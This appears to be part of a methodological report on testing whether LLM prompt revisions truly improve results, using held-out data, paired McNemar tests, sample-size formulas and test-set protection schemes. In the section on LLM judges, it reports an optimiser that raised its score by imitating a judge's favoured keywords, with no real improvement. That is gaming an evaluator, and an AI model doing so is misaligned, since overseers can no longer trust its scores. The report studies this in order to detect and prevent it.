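The two revisions tied on the development set but differed by 8.34 percentage points on the held-out cases, where one beat the original and the other did worse. Luck probably widened this gap, because these were the best and worst of seven revisions on the held-out cases, and rerunning the original prompts changed their accuracy by about 3.3 points. On a second set of 120 cases, the better revision again beat the original, by 5 points.

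### A research agent with answers in its prompt

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) concludes that researchers choosing between prompts need separate evaluation data to avoid selection bias, not to stop the model from learning the development cases, since its weights stay fixed. But the prompt itself can contain those cases. Worked examples include them on purpose, which is harmless as long as the same cases don't appear in the test. An algorithm that revises the prompt using the correct answers may also copy them into the instructions.

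Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) studied luck and copying together in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. Their agent, based on GPT-5.4, searched a fixed collection of news articles and wrote reports with citations. GEPA revised the agent's two prompts, one for planning and writing and the other for searching.

A report with the wrong answer scored 0. Other reports scored from 0 to 1, depending on whether their links worked, the cited pages were relevant and supported the claims, and the citations were numbered correctly. Software checked the links and numbering, LLM judges assessed relevance and support, and no people scored the reports.

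GEPA used 24 tasks for feedback and another 24 to choose between versions of the prompt. The test set had 500 tasks. No topic appeared in more than one set.

| Prompts | 24 selection tasks | 500 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.672 | 0.702 |
| Best revision | 0.874 | 0.781 |
| Gain | 0.202 | 0.079 |

The gain on new topics had a 95% confidence interval of 0.051 to 0.107, which excludes zero, but it was less than half the gain on the selection tasks. The revised prompts did better on 287 test tasks, worse on 147 and the same on 66.

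Luck could account for much of the difference. Scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of about 0.29, so the standard error of a mean over 24 tasks is about 0.06. GEPA produced seven versions, counting the original. If all seven were equally good and their errors were independent, the winner's score would be about 0.08 too high on average. The actual winner scored 0.093 higher on the selection tasks than on the test, while the original scored 0.030 lower, which added to the apparent gain. This estimate is rough because the versions were not equally good and were scored on the same tasks.

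Lumer and colleagues repeated the optimisation with two more random seeds, which change the random choices the algorithm makes.

| Run | Gain on selection tasks | Gain on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

The test gain averaged 0.107 and was statistically significant in all three runs. The gap between the two gains varied from 0.034 to 0.160. Chance would produce this kind of variation, though three runs are too few to estimate its size well.

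### What the copied answers did

In the best version from the first run, questions from the feedback tasks, with their answers and sources, made up 52% of the planning prompt and 39% of the search prompt. The answers included the number of languages a model supported and the date of a central bank's policy.

The copied answers could hardly have inflated the selection score, because the selection tasks covered different topics. The share of copied text and the selection score rose together across the seven versions, but GEPA also added useful general rules in the same revisions.

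To see whether the copied answers helped anywhere, the researchers compared the prompts on the 24 feedback tasks the answers came from. The revised prompts beat the original by 0.090, about the same as the 0.079 on new topics. The agent found the right answer in 92% of these tasks with either version, so there were few errors for the copied answers to correct. They may be more useful to a model that often gets the answers wrong.

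The researchers also wrote 96 new questions on the same topics. The gain was 0.071 on topics with copied answers and 0.154 on the others, so there was again no sign of a benefit from copying. These tests can't rule one out, however, because the margin of error for the 24 feedback tasks would be about 0.13 if scores varied as much as on the main test.

Lumer and colleagues then removed the copied answers and two worked citation examples from the best version and kept the general rules, calling the result a hand-written recipe. The rules told the agent to put the answer first, support each claim with its own citation, check that the page contained the claim, cite only pages in the collection, and number the citations in order.

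| Prompts | Average score on 100 test tasks |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.684 |
| Recipe | 0.731 |
| Best revision | 0.767 |

The recipe kept 57% of the gain. With only 100 tasks, though, the recipe's advantage over the original could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.106), and so could the full version's advantage over the recipe (−0.021 to 0.096). The test also doesn't show that a person could have skipped the search, because the researchers took the rules from GEPA's prompt, and someone without that prompt might not have thought of them.

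### Separate comments or one score

In the experiments so far, GEPA received separate comments on each part of the score, such as whether the links worked and whether the sources supported the claims. Lumer and colleagues tried replacing these comments with a single overall score. They also tried two variants that kept the comments, one with a coarser scale and one in which the judges scored everything three times. They scored all the resulting prompts in the same way on 120 test tasks.

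| Feedback to GEPA | Gain on selection tasks | Gain on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate comments | +0.118 | +0.075 |
| Separate comments, coarser scale | +0.150 | +0.079 |
| Separate comments, scored three times | +0.109 | +0.059 |
| One overall score | +0.040 | −0.021 |

The result makes sense, because a low overall score doesn't tell the model that rewrites the prompt what went wrong.

But each condition had only two runs, too few to support the paper's claim that separate comments are "the causal ingredient" behind the gain. With the single score, GEPA either found no revision worth keeping or kept one that did worse on the test, so the negative average may come from one bad revision. The comments came from LLM judges and software, so the experiment also doesn't show how much human comments would help.

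### Rules that are too narrow

Even without copying an answer, a reviser can write a rule that fits little more than the case that prompted it. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an object-counting task, where a broad rule is to list every item before counting and a narrow one is to count tomatoes as vegetables. The narrow rule may correct an error, but it is useless for most other questions.

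They describe the combined cost of length and narrowness as

*I*(*p*) = length in tokens × (1 − average scope)

A rule's scope is its relevance to the full range of inputs, from 0 to 1. A prompt's penalty is its length in tokens multiplied by one minus its average scope, so a 100-token prompt with an average scope of 0.8 has a penalty of 20. If someone adds 100 tokens of narrow rules and the average scope falls to 0.5, the penalty rises to 100. The formula is a way of thinking about the problem, since nobody can measure scope exactly.

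Their method, TextReg, uses language models to keep this cost down:

1. Sort each criticism of the current prompt into a general rule, a patch for one case or a comment on style, and discard the last two. Rules that keep coming up count as more likely to be general.
2. After each rewrite, check whether the prompt has grown by more than 20% and whether its rules have become narrower.
3. If either has happened, ask for the next rewrite to be shorter or more general, but keep any correction that the task needs.

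A narrow rule can also do harm when the model applies it too widely, which may have happened with Cohn and colleagues' correction for the runoff arrow.

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports a much larger decline. Singh used a reimplementation of GEPA to revise a prompt for GPT-4o mini on 30 hard arithmetic problems with known answers. On 50 other problems, the original prompt scored 62.4% and the revised prompts averaged 34.0% over five runs. A fixed prompt with a step-by-step instruction scored 68.0%. Singh attributes the decline to a few similar failures among the 30 problems, which led GEPA to a narrow strategy that did not work on the rest.

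The published figures don't fit this explanation well. In the one run with detailed results, the original prompt scored 33.3% on the 30 training problems. A prompt that is right 62.4% of the time would score that low on about one in a thousand sets of 30. GEPA then raised the training score to 40.0%, so it had not fitted those problems closely. The training problems may have been much harder, or Singh may have scored the two sets differently. According to the paper itself, some of its training scores are impossible with 30 problems. The result is a good reason to compare a revised prompt with the original on new cases, but it is weak evidence that narrow rules caused the decline.

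### Fitting one kind of task or one model

A prompt can pass a test on new cases and still fail when the task changes. Fu and colleagues revised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects, then tested the prompts on puzzles with seven. They compared TextReg with TextGrad and a similar algorithm, REVOLVE. All the puzzles had known answers. The table shows averages for two types of puzzle and two models.

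| Algorithm | Length after 12 revisions | Accuracy before revision | After 6 revisions | After 12 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 351 tokens | 42.0% | 42.3% | 39.8% |
| REVOLVE | 131 tokens | 42.0% | 42.2% | 43.9% |
| TextReg | 160 tokens | 42.0% | 48.6% | 47.0% |

TextGrad expanded the original 41-token prompt to more than eight times its length without improving its performance on the harder puzzles. REVOLVE's prompts were shorter than TextReg's but less accurate, so length was not the only problem.

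On held-out puzzles with three objects, however, TextGrad scored higher than TextReg, with 92.2% against 91.5% on one type and 89.8% against 86.0% on the other. Someone who tested only on more puzzles of the same size would have chosen TextGrad's prompts.

The harder test also used different models from the one Fu and colleagues used for the revisions, so the change of model may explain part of TextGrad's problem. When they used Llama 3 8B for both revising and testing, TextReg still did better on one type of seven-object puzzle, but only by 50.8% to 47.6%.

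Marchenko and Somov separately tested whether revised prompts still help on a different model. They took four prompts that had significantly improved Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on its worst group, in tests on toxic comments in several languages and on contradictions between sentences, and ran them on GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the gains carried over to either model, and in three of the eight comparisons the revised prompt did significantly worse than the original.

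Luck in choosing the prompts could explain gains that shrink towards zero on a new test, but not significant losses. The prompts had probably corrected errors specific to Gemma. Four prompts are a small sample, and Fu and colleagues' prompts did carry over to other models. But a team that switches to a newer model can't assume that its old revisions still help.

### Fitting an LLM judge

When an LLM judge scores the outputs, it may be easier for an algorithm to satisfy the judge than to improve the outputs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge whose scores depended partly on certain keywords. The optimiser was not given this information, but it found prompts that imitated the judge's wording, and the score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% without a real gain in precision.

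Wahi also tried to improve a judge of code quality by revising its instructions, but the judge overfitted too, fitting the 10 cases used for tuning better than it fitted human judgement in general. The wider benchmark had reference labels for 54 software projects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review of this kind of failure, points out that people had labelled only 15 of these. A model calibrated to human labels had labelled the other 39, so agreement with the benchmark is not the same as agreement with people.

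New cases don't solve this problem if the same judge scores them. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) tested revised prompts on 2,541 legal questions. When the same judge guided the revisions and scored the test, the scores of four models rose by 2.8 to 6.7 points. With so many questions, the gains are unlikely to be luck, but the answers may only have moved closer to what that judge scores highly, without getting better. All four models gained more with Qwen3-32B as the judge than with DeepSeek-V3.

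Some gains persist when the judge changes, as the Prompt Duel Optimizer's lead over SPO did. When Lumer and colleagues rescored 12 of their research tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, the gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 from the original judges. Twelve tasks are too few to show that the gain was larger with the new judge, but there was no sign that the improvement was limited to the original judges' scores.

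### Fitting human raters

A prompt could fit people's preferences in the same way, for example by getting the model to use the confident wording that made Park and colleagues' readers report fewer errors.

There is less direct evidence of overfitting to human raters than to LLM judges, mainly because it is expensive to collect. Researchers would need one group of people to rate traces through many rounds of revision and another group to rate the final traces. A later fall in ratings may also occur because the raters have become stricter (criteria drift), rather than because the prompt is overfitted.

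The closest evidence comes from *CALICO* (2026), a system that helps researchers label text. Two human coders labelled the same texts for self-disclosure, or how much people reveal about themselves. An optimiser revised the same starting prompt twice, once using coder A's labels and once using coder B's. *CALICO* then tested both versions against both coders' labels on held-out texts.

| Prompt tuned to | Agreement with coder A | Agreement with coder B |
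|---|---|---|
| Coder A | 75.2% | 41.0% |
| Coder B | 51.4% | 71.4% |

Each prompt agreed much better with the coder whose labels were used to optimise it. If the optimiser had only made the shared instructions clearer, both prompts should have agreed about equally well with each coder.

The prompts may not be at fault. A prompt that reproduced coder A's labels perfectly would agree with coder B only as often as coder A does. If the two coders understood the categories differently, no prompt could match both. The first prompt is a success for a researcher who wants to extend coder A's work to more texts, but it becomes a problem when the researcher assumes that any competent coder would have chosen the same labels.

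*Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports a related problem with training models' weights on individual people's ratings of texts. The trained models did better than untrained ones but did not predict new people's ratings well. Adding information about the new raters' backgrounds made almost no difference.

Both studies used labels or ratings of texts, so they don't show how strongly a chain-of-thought prompt would fit people's ratings of the model's reasoning. The effect could be large where raters disagree as much as they did in *Long Listening Thoughts*. A team with a single rater couldn't tell which of that person's choices others would share.

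## How to test whether a revision is a real improvement

A fair test compares the old and new prompts on cases that nobody used during the revision, with raters who had no part in it. The steps below combine controls from several studies, but no single study used all of them with human raters.

1. Before revising, group the cases that share a source, such as one exam question. Assign each whole group to the development set or the test set.
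2. Choose the main measure, the smallest gain worth having and the number of test cases.
3. Revise the prompt using only the development set. Then freeze the final prompt, the rubric, the model version and its settings.
4. Run the old and new prompts on every test case.
5. Give all the traces to new raters in random order, without telling them which prompt produced which.
6. Compare the prompts case by case and report the result, whatever it is. If someone revises the prompt again because of it, the next test needs new cases.

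Old ratings can't replace step 5, because the raters' standards may have changed since then (criteria drift). Each control helps to reveal a different problem:

| Problem | Control |
|---|---|
| The winning version was lucky on the development cases | New cases, scored once |
| The prompt contains answers to some cases | New cases from other sources |
| A rule fits only a few cases | New cases from other sources |
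| The prompt suits only one kind of task | Some test cases of another kind |
| The prompt suits one rater or LLM judge | New raters |
| Raters have become more lenient | A frozen rubric, with old and new traces mixed |
| Raters expect the new prompt to be better | Hiding the version |

How to split the cases into development and test sets depends on where people will use the prompt. If a teacher only wants to mark more answers to the same Linux exam, the test can use other students' answers to the same questions. If the prompt is for next year's exam, the test should use questions that never came up during development. Otherwise, a rule about `ls -l` could raise the score on both sets and still be useless next year. Lumer and colleagues kept all questions from the same source article together for a similar reason.

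### Hiding the version from raters

Raters who know which traces are new may unintentionally score them more generously, so it helps to hide this from them, along with what the team hopes to find. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, five raters did not know which model had written each response, but they knew the study's hypotheses. One rater was the author, and three were from the author's family. The author therefore does not treat their ratings as independent evidence.

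Each rater should score traces from both the old and new prompts for the same cases, at separate points in the session. If the more lenient raters scored most of the new traces, the new prompt would look better than it is.

Hiding the prompt version from raters can fail when the traces look different, for example because only the new prompt asks for quotations from the rubric. To check for this, raters can guess which prompt produced each trace after they have finished scoring. If they are right much more than half the time, their scores may reflect the version as well as the reasoning.

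### Opening the test set once

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, showed how much a test score can rise if the test cases leak into the revision. Their optimiser, based on GPT-5, rewrote a prompt for deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law. The original prompt got 44 of 64 test cases right. The revised prompt got 47 right when the optimiser worked without access to those cases, and 61 when it received them as feedback.

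In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) opened the test set only once. The study used a model with three differently worded prompts to extract the same facts from hospital discharge summaries, such as whether the patient had a kidney injury. The possible answers were yes, no and not documented. On a set of 150 summaries, one prompt often produced different answers from the other two, so a larger model rewrote it. Two rounds of rewriting reduced the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75.

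Murin then locked all three prompts and ran them on another 150 summaries. The median kappa between prompts was 0.70 on both sets, so there was no sign that the rewriting had helped only on the first set. Murin made no changes after seeing the second result. The project also stored a list of the summaries in each set, with a digital fingerprint to detect any later change to the list.

Murin's study had no human labels, so it measured only whether the prompts agreed with each other, and three prompts can all make the same mistake. Murin also tested only the final prompts on the second set, so the result does not show that the rewriting improved anything. To show that, Murin would have to run the old prompt on the same summaries.

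### Comparing the two prompts case by case

When two prompts run on the same cases, only the cases where their results differ help show which is better. If each trace either passes or fails, the revision fixes a case when the old trace failed and the new one passes, and breaks a case when the reverse happens. If the prompts are equally good, each changed case is as likely to be a fix as a break.

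The exact McNemar test calculates how surprising the observed split would be. With *b* fixed cases and *c* broken ones, the two-sided p-value is

*p* = 2 × P(*X* ≥ max(*b*, *c*)), up to a maximum of 1

where *X* is the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin.

In the CoTAL study, the number of wrong scores on the Engineering Task fell from four to two among 32 test answers. At best, the new prompt corrected two scores and made none wrong. If corrections and new errors were equally likely, both changes would be corrections a quarter of the time, so the two-sided *p* = 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. If the prompt corrected three scores and made one wrong, *p* is 0.625.

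No revision could have passed this test at the usual 5% level. The old prompt made only four errors, and fixing all four without introducing new ones would give *p* = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Even with no new errors, a revision must fix at least six to get below 0.05. A team can do this calculation before paying anyone to rate traces.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared three prompts for classifying documents. Because every prompt ran on the same documents, it used a paired test, the exact McNemar test, for each pair of prompts. It rejected unpaired tests, which treat the results as if they came from separate sets of documents, as invalid and less powerful in this situation. It then corrected for the number of comparisons with the Holm–Bonferroni method. With three comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05.

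### How many cases a test needs

The number of cases depends on the gain *g* that the team wants to detect and on the share of cases *d* that change in either direction. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at a two-sided 5% level, the approximate number is

*n* = (1.96 × √*d* + 0.84 × √(*d* − *g*²))² / *g*²

Suppose 20% of cases change and the gain is 5 percentage points. The revision then fixes 12.5% of cases and breaks 7.5%, and the test needs about 626 cases. The table shows other combinations.

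| Share of cases that change | 5-point gain | 10-point gain | 20-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 312 | 77 | Impossible |
| 20% | 626 | 155 | 37 |
| 30% | 940 | 234 | 57 |

The smallest numbers are too low, because the formula is an approximation that is less accurate when few cases change. With 50 cases, of which 20% change, a test can reliably detect only gains of about 17 points or more. A smaller observed gain may be real, but the result is inconclusive.

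Pairing, which means testing both prompts on the same cases, greatly reduces the number of cases needed. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% with separate cases for each prompt would take about 1,250 cases per prompt. In 40 comparisons between models on public benchmarks, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that an unpaired formula typically gave a sample size 2.15 times as large as the paired one.

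Kotawala also warns of an easy mistake with common sample-size calculators, which is to take the number for an unpaired test and multiply it by one minus the correlation between the two sets of results. In an example with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this gave 515 cases with three of the five tools tested, when the right number was 1,028. The shortcut fails with those three tools because their output reflects the variation in only one set of results, while a paired test depends on the variation in the difference between the two.

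For ratings on a scale, the calculation uses the difference between the two ratings of each case. If these differences have a standard deviation of *s*, the test needs about

*n* = (2.80 × *s* / *g*)²

cases. When *s* is 1 on a five-point scale, detecting a gain of 0.2 points takes 196 cases, and 50 cases are enough only for a gain of about 0.4. The development set can provide a rough estimate of *s*, or of *d* for pass-or-fail ratings.

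### Why more ratings are not more cases

Three raters who score the same 50 traces produce 150 ratings from only 50 cases. If one exam answer is unusually hard to mark, all three ratings of its trace will tend to be low, so the second and third ratings partly repeat the first. A test that counted the ratings as 150 independent cases would understate the uncertainty in its result.

With *k* raters per case and a correlation of ρ between their ratings of the same case, the variance of the average is

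(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*

times the variance with one rater. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of sycophancy on medical questions, used this formula to plan its human labelling. With a correlation of 0.5, a second rater reduced the variance to 0.75 of its original value, whereas a fully independent rating would have halved it.

With three raters and the same correlation, the factor is 0.67, so the 50 cases are as informative as 75 cases with one rating each. Even with unlimited raters, they would be only as informative as 100. A team that can collect 150 ratings per prompt will therefore usually learn more from 150 cases, with a second rater on some of them to measure agreement.

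Cases from the same source can also resemble each other. The 480 items in *Why LLMs Give In* came from ten medical questions, with 48 items each. The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items per question and ρ is the correlation between items from the same question. If ρ were only 0.1, the design effect would be 5.7, and the 480 items would provide about as much information as 84 independent ones.

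Allowing for similarity between questions on the same subject can change a conclusion. Kotawala looked at nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten of a benchmark with 12,032 questions. Four of the gaps were too small to detect reliably with that many questions, and the number rose to six after Kotawala allowed for this similarity.

When cases have repeated ratings, the simplest solution is to average the ratings for each case and use the averages in the paired test. When several cases share a source, such as an exam question, the team can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole sources instead of single answers.

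The raters are a sample too, and adding cases won't remove their individual preferences. If one of two raters dislikes long traces, that preference affects every case. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that p-values rose when the analysis accounted for how each rater behaved across items. The ideal number of raters also rose, from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. Few teams can recruit that many people to check reasoning, but a result from two raters is mainly evidence about what those two people think.

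### What a rising average can hide

A revised prompt can score better on average but fail on cases that the old one got right. Mitra and Mahmud counted the cases that revisions fixed separately from those they broke, in 19 optimisation runs on five benchmarks. GPT-5 revised prompts for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 Mini over at most three rounds. The scores came from labelled answers, a program or an LLM judge, depending on the benchmark, and no people rated the reasoning.

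Seventeen of the runs ended with an edited prompt. On average, these prompts gained 7.9 percentage points on the validation cases and 5.2 on the test cases, so about a third of the gain did not carry over. The optimiser used the validation cases both for feedback and to choose between versions, which gave it two ways to overfit them. Of the 12 prompts that improved on the validation cases, three did slightly worse on the test cases.

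The table shows what happened to individual test cases in five of the nine combinations of benchmark and model. The last column gives the exact McNemar p-value for each split.

| Task and model | Cases | Fixed | Broken | Change in accuracy (points) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, GPT-4o mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −2.0 | 1.00 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| General knowledge, GPT-4o mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +2.0 | 0.34 |
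| Following instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +23.8 | 0.01 |
| Removing private details, GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +26.3 | 0.002 |

In the second row, the original prompt described the task in one sentence, telling the model to decide whether the statement was hearsay. GPT-5 replaced this sentence with a six-step procedure, and validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%. On the test, the number of right answers rose only from 35 to 36 out of 49, but 13 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

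The four combinations missing from the table weren't significant at the 5% level either. Tests this small can easily miss a real gain, so these results don't show that the other revisions were useless.

Reading the cases a revision broke can change a decision that the average seems to support. In the exam example, a revision might fix ten small spelling deductions but start giving full marks to commands that delete the wrong files, so a teacher could reasonably keep the old prompt. For scaled ratings, a team can count the traces that gained at least one point and those that lost at least one.

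In a small follow-up on the hearsay task, telling the optimiser which cases it had broken reduced the number of changed cases on the working set from 5.2 to 3.1 per round. But with or without this information, test accuracy ended up more than five points below the original prompt's.

Case-by-case results also show which errors no revision fixed. In Ji's study of agents that judged evidence, the agents misjudged 49 of the 120 held-out cases with the original prompts and with every revision. In 40 of these, they rejected a claim that the evidence supported. Taking a vote among the revised prompts could not have fixed any of the 49.

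### Controls for length, examples and chance

A revised prompt is often longer than the old one and contains more worked examples. If it does better, the reason may be the extra material in general rather than the specific corrections made in response to the raters. Cohn and colleagues' study of pupils' science answers could not separate these explanations, but testing a few additional prompts can.

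| Prompt to compare with the revision | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| The old prompt | Whether the whole revision helped |
| The old prompt with general advice added, at the new length | Whether the specific corrections helped |
| The old prompt with random examples, as many as in the new one | Whether the choice of examples helped |

Rating four prompts takes twice as long as rating two. If the cases have reference labels, a team can run the extra comparisons with automatic scoring and keep the human raters for the old and new prompts. Automatic scoring measures improvement in the answers but not in the reasoning.

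Running the old prompt twice shows how much results change by chance. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on 42 instruction-following cases, one result changed. In a separate run on the same cases, ten results changed with an edited prompt, so most of those changes were probably due to the edit. On 30 competition maths problems, the model solved four in the first run and three in the second with the same prompt. Results varied even though they had set the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's choice of words, to zero.

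In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt five times. On 30 problems from the AIME maths competition, the small model Qwen3.5-9B averaged 63.0% with the original prompt (95% interval 59.7% to 66.3%) and 60.7% with GEPA's revision (56.7% to 63.3%). The intervals overlapped, so either prompt could have scored higher in a single run.

These intervals cover only the variation between runs on the same 30 problems. At an accuracy of 63%, the choice of problems alone gives the score a standard error of about 9 points, which repeating the runs does not reduce. When human time is the main constraint, rating new cases is more useful than rating repeated traces for old ones.

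### Replacing a used test set

Most teams will want to revise the prompt again after a test. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning each one into a validation set after use. People can then read the failures in the old set and learn from them.

The cost is that every test needs new cases. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for the total. To measure *T* versions, each on its own test set, with a probability of at least 1 − δ that every score is within ε of the truth, the team needs

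*T* × ln(2*T*/δ) / (2ε²)

cases. For ten versions, 95% confidence and an error of at most 10 percentage points, this is about 3,000 cases, or 300 per version.

If the team had chosen all ten versions before testing any of them, the same 300 cases would be enough to test them all. Reusing the cases becomes a problem when the team chooses each version after seeing the previous result. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), the error after testing *k* models on *n* cases grows roughly with √(log *k* / *n*) if people choose the models independently of the test cases. If each choice depends on earlier results, the error can grow with √(*k*/*n*) in the worst case.

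In practice, reuse usually does less damage than that. The paper's explanation is that the models people test tend to be similar, so they get many of the same cases right and wrong. Successive versions of a prompt are probably similar too, but a large rewrite may not be.

### How Thresholdout protects a test set

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets people check many versions against one test set. It reveals a test score only when that score is clearly different from the score on the development set. Applied to prompts, it works like this:

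1. Set a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget for the number of test scores that the software may reveal. Add random noise to the threshold.
2. When someone submits a prompt, calculate its average score on the development set and on the test set.
3. Add fresh noise to the threshold for this comparison, and check whether the two averages differ by more than the result.
4. If they don't, report the development score. The person learns only that the test score is close to it.
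5. If they do, report the test score with some noise added. Then reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold in step 1.
6. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose a prompt scores 80% on the development set and 79% on the test set. The software will probably report 80%. If the test score is only 65%, it will report that score with some noise added, such as 66%, so the person can tell that the prompt has overfitted. The noise makes it hard to work out the results of individual test cases by submitting many slightly different prompts.

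The researchers tried this in a simulation with 10,000 test cases and random labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. When they used an ordinary test set both to choose variables and to measure accuracy, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate. With Thresholdout, there was essentially no overfitting to the test set.

This method works poorly with a small set of human ratings. Suppose a team wants to check ten prompts, with at most one warning, and be 95% sure that every answer is within 10 points of the truth. The conditions in the researchers' proof require about a million test cases for this. The researchers did not intend those conditions for direct use, and their simulation shows that far fewer cases can work. But if each set has 100 cases, a prompt that is right 70% of the time on both kinds of cases will have scores that differ by more than 4 points about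 half the time, and these false alarms would quickly use up the budget of warnings.

A higher threshold would prevent most false alarms but also hide moderate overfitting. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) makes the general point that a reusable test set does not remove the uncertainty of a small sample.

People would also have to rate a full set of new test traces for every prompt, even when the software then hides the scores. The guarantee assumes that a trace always receives the same score, which is not true if the raters' standards drift.

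### Answering only "accept" or "reject"

A simpler way to protect a test set is to reveal as little as possible about it. A colleague who takes no part in the revision keeps the test cases, has each new prompt scored and replies only "accept" or "reject". Ten replies can form at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences. If the person revising the prompt receives no other information, each sequence leads to one final prompt, so at most 1,024 final prompts are possible.

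For one prompt chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its average score on *n* cases is wrong by more than ε to 2 exp(−2*n*ε²). Multiplying this by 1,024 covers all the possible prompts. With 100 cases and a 5% chance of error,

1,024 × 2 exp(−200ε²) = 0.05

ε = √(ln(2 × 1,024 / 0.05) / 200) ≈ 0.23

The final prompt's test score is within 23 percentage points of its true quality with 95% confidence. For a single prompt chosen in advance, the same calculation gives 14 points, so the ten replies widen the margin of error by at most 9 points.

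The limit depends on several assumptions:

- The test cases are independent draws from the same source as the future cases.
- Each score is between 0 and 1, and the raters apply the same standard throughout.
- The team sets the maximum number of replies before it begins.
- The person revising the prompt learns nothing else about the test cases. One look at a failed trace, or a remark from a rater over lunch, would break this condition.

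With 100 cases, the limit on the error is 23 points, which is too wide to confirm most revisions. The team would need about 530 cases to reduce it to 10 points, and about 2,100 to reduce it to 5. These limits apply to a single prompt's score. The difference between two prompts' scores can range from −1 to 1, which doubles the limit to 46 points with 100 cases. These are worst-case limits, and the actual error will usually be much smaller.

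Allowing fewer acceptances makes the limit tighter. If the team stops after two acceptances, ten replies can form only 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 histories, and the limit for one prompt falls to about 20 points. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in a second algorithm, SparseValidate, which separately caps the number of questions and the number of positive answers.

Such limited feedback need not make the search less effective. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents based on Claude develop machine-learning models for eight datasets. Some agents saw each model's full validation score, while others learned only whether it beat the best so far. The agents given less feedback did as well or better.

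The validation sets in that study had at least 5,000 cases, and the agents were training models rather than revising prompts. With fewer cases, an "accept" will more often be due to chance. A person revising a prompt also needs to know what went wrong, which they can learn from the development set.

### Guarantees based on the wording of the prompt

Instead of counting replies, researchers can calculate a limit from the prompt itself. A short, natural prompt such as "Is this hate speech?" is one that a language model might have written without seeing any labelled cases. A long prompt full of unusual details has more room to contain information that suits only the tuning cases. A simplified version of the formula is

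true error ≤ measured error + √((ln(1/*P*) + ln(*n*/δ)) / (2*n*))

where *P* is the probability that a language model gives to the exact wording of the prompt. The model can be told about the task, but not about the cases used to measure the error. Because the formula covers every possible prompt at once, it remains valid when people choose the prompt using those same cases.

In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tested this approach on hate-speech detection with 150 to 300 labelled comments. Earlier work had produced useful limits only with much more data. Madras and colleagues told the language model what the prompt was for, which made sensible prompts more probable and improved the limit.

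| How the team chose the prompt | Error on tuning cases | Upper limit on true error | Error on test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 0.087 | 1.63 | 0.141 |
| Lowest limit | 0.131 | 0.468 | 0.112 |

For the second prompt, "Is this hate speech?", the test suggested a true error of about 11%, with an upper limit of 46.8% at 90% confidence. The researchers say this limit is not yet tight enough to be useful, but a limit above 100%, like the first prompt's, gives no information at all. The second prompt also made fewer errors on the test, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

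The result supports preferring short, general wording when two prompts do about equally well. It is much less useful for a typical chain-of-thought prompt, which includes a rubric and several worked examples. Suppose such a prompt has 500 tokens, and the language model assigns them an average log probability of −2, or about a one-in-seven chance per token. Then ln(1/*P*) is 1,000. With 160 cases, the formula adds about 1.8 to the measured error, so the limit is meaningless. Reducing the added term to 0.1 would take about 50,000 cases, far more than the 626 needed to compare two prompts directly in the earlier example.
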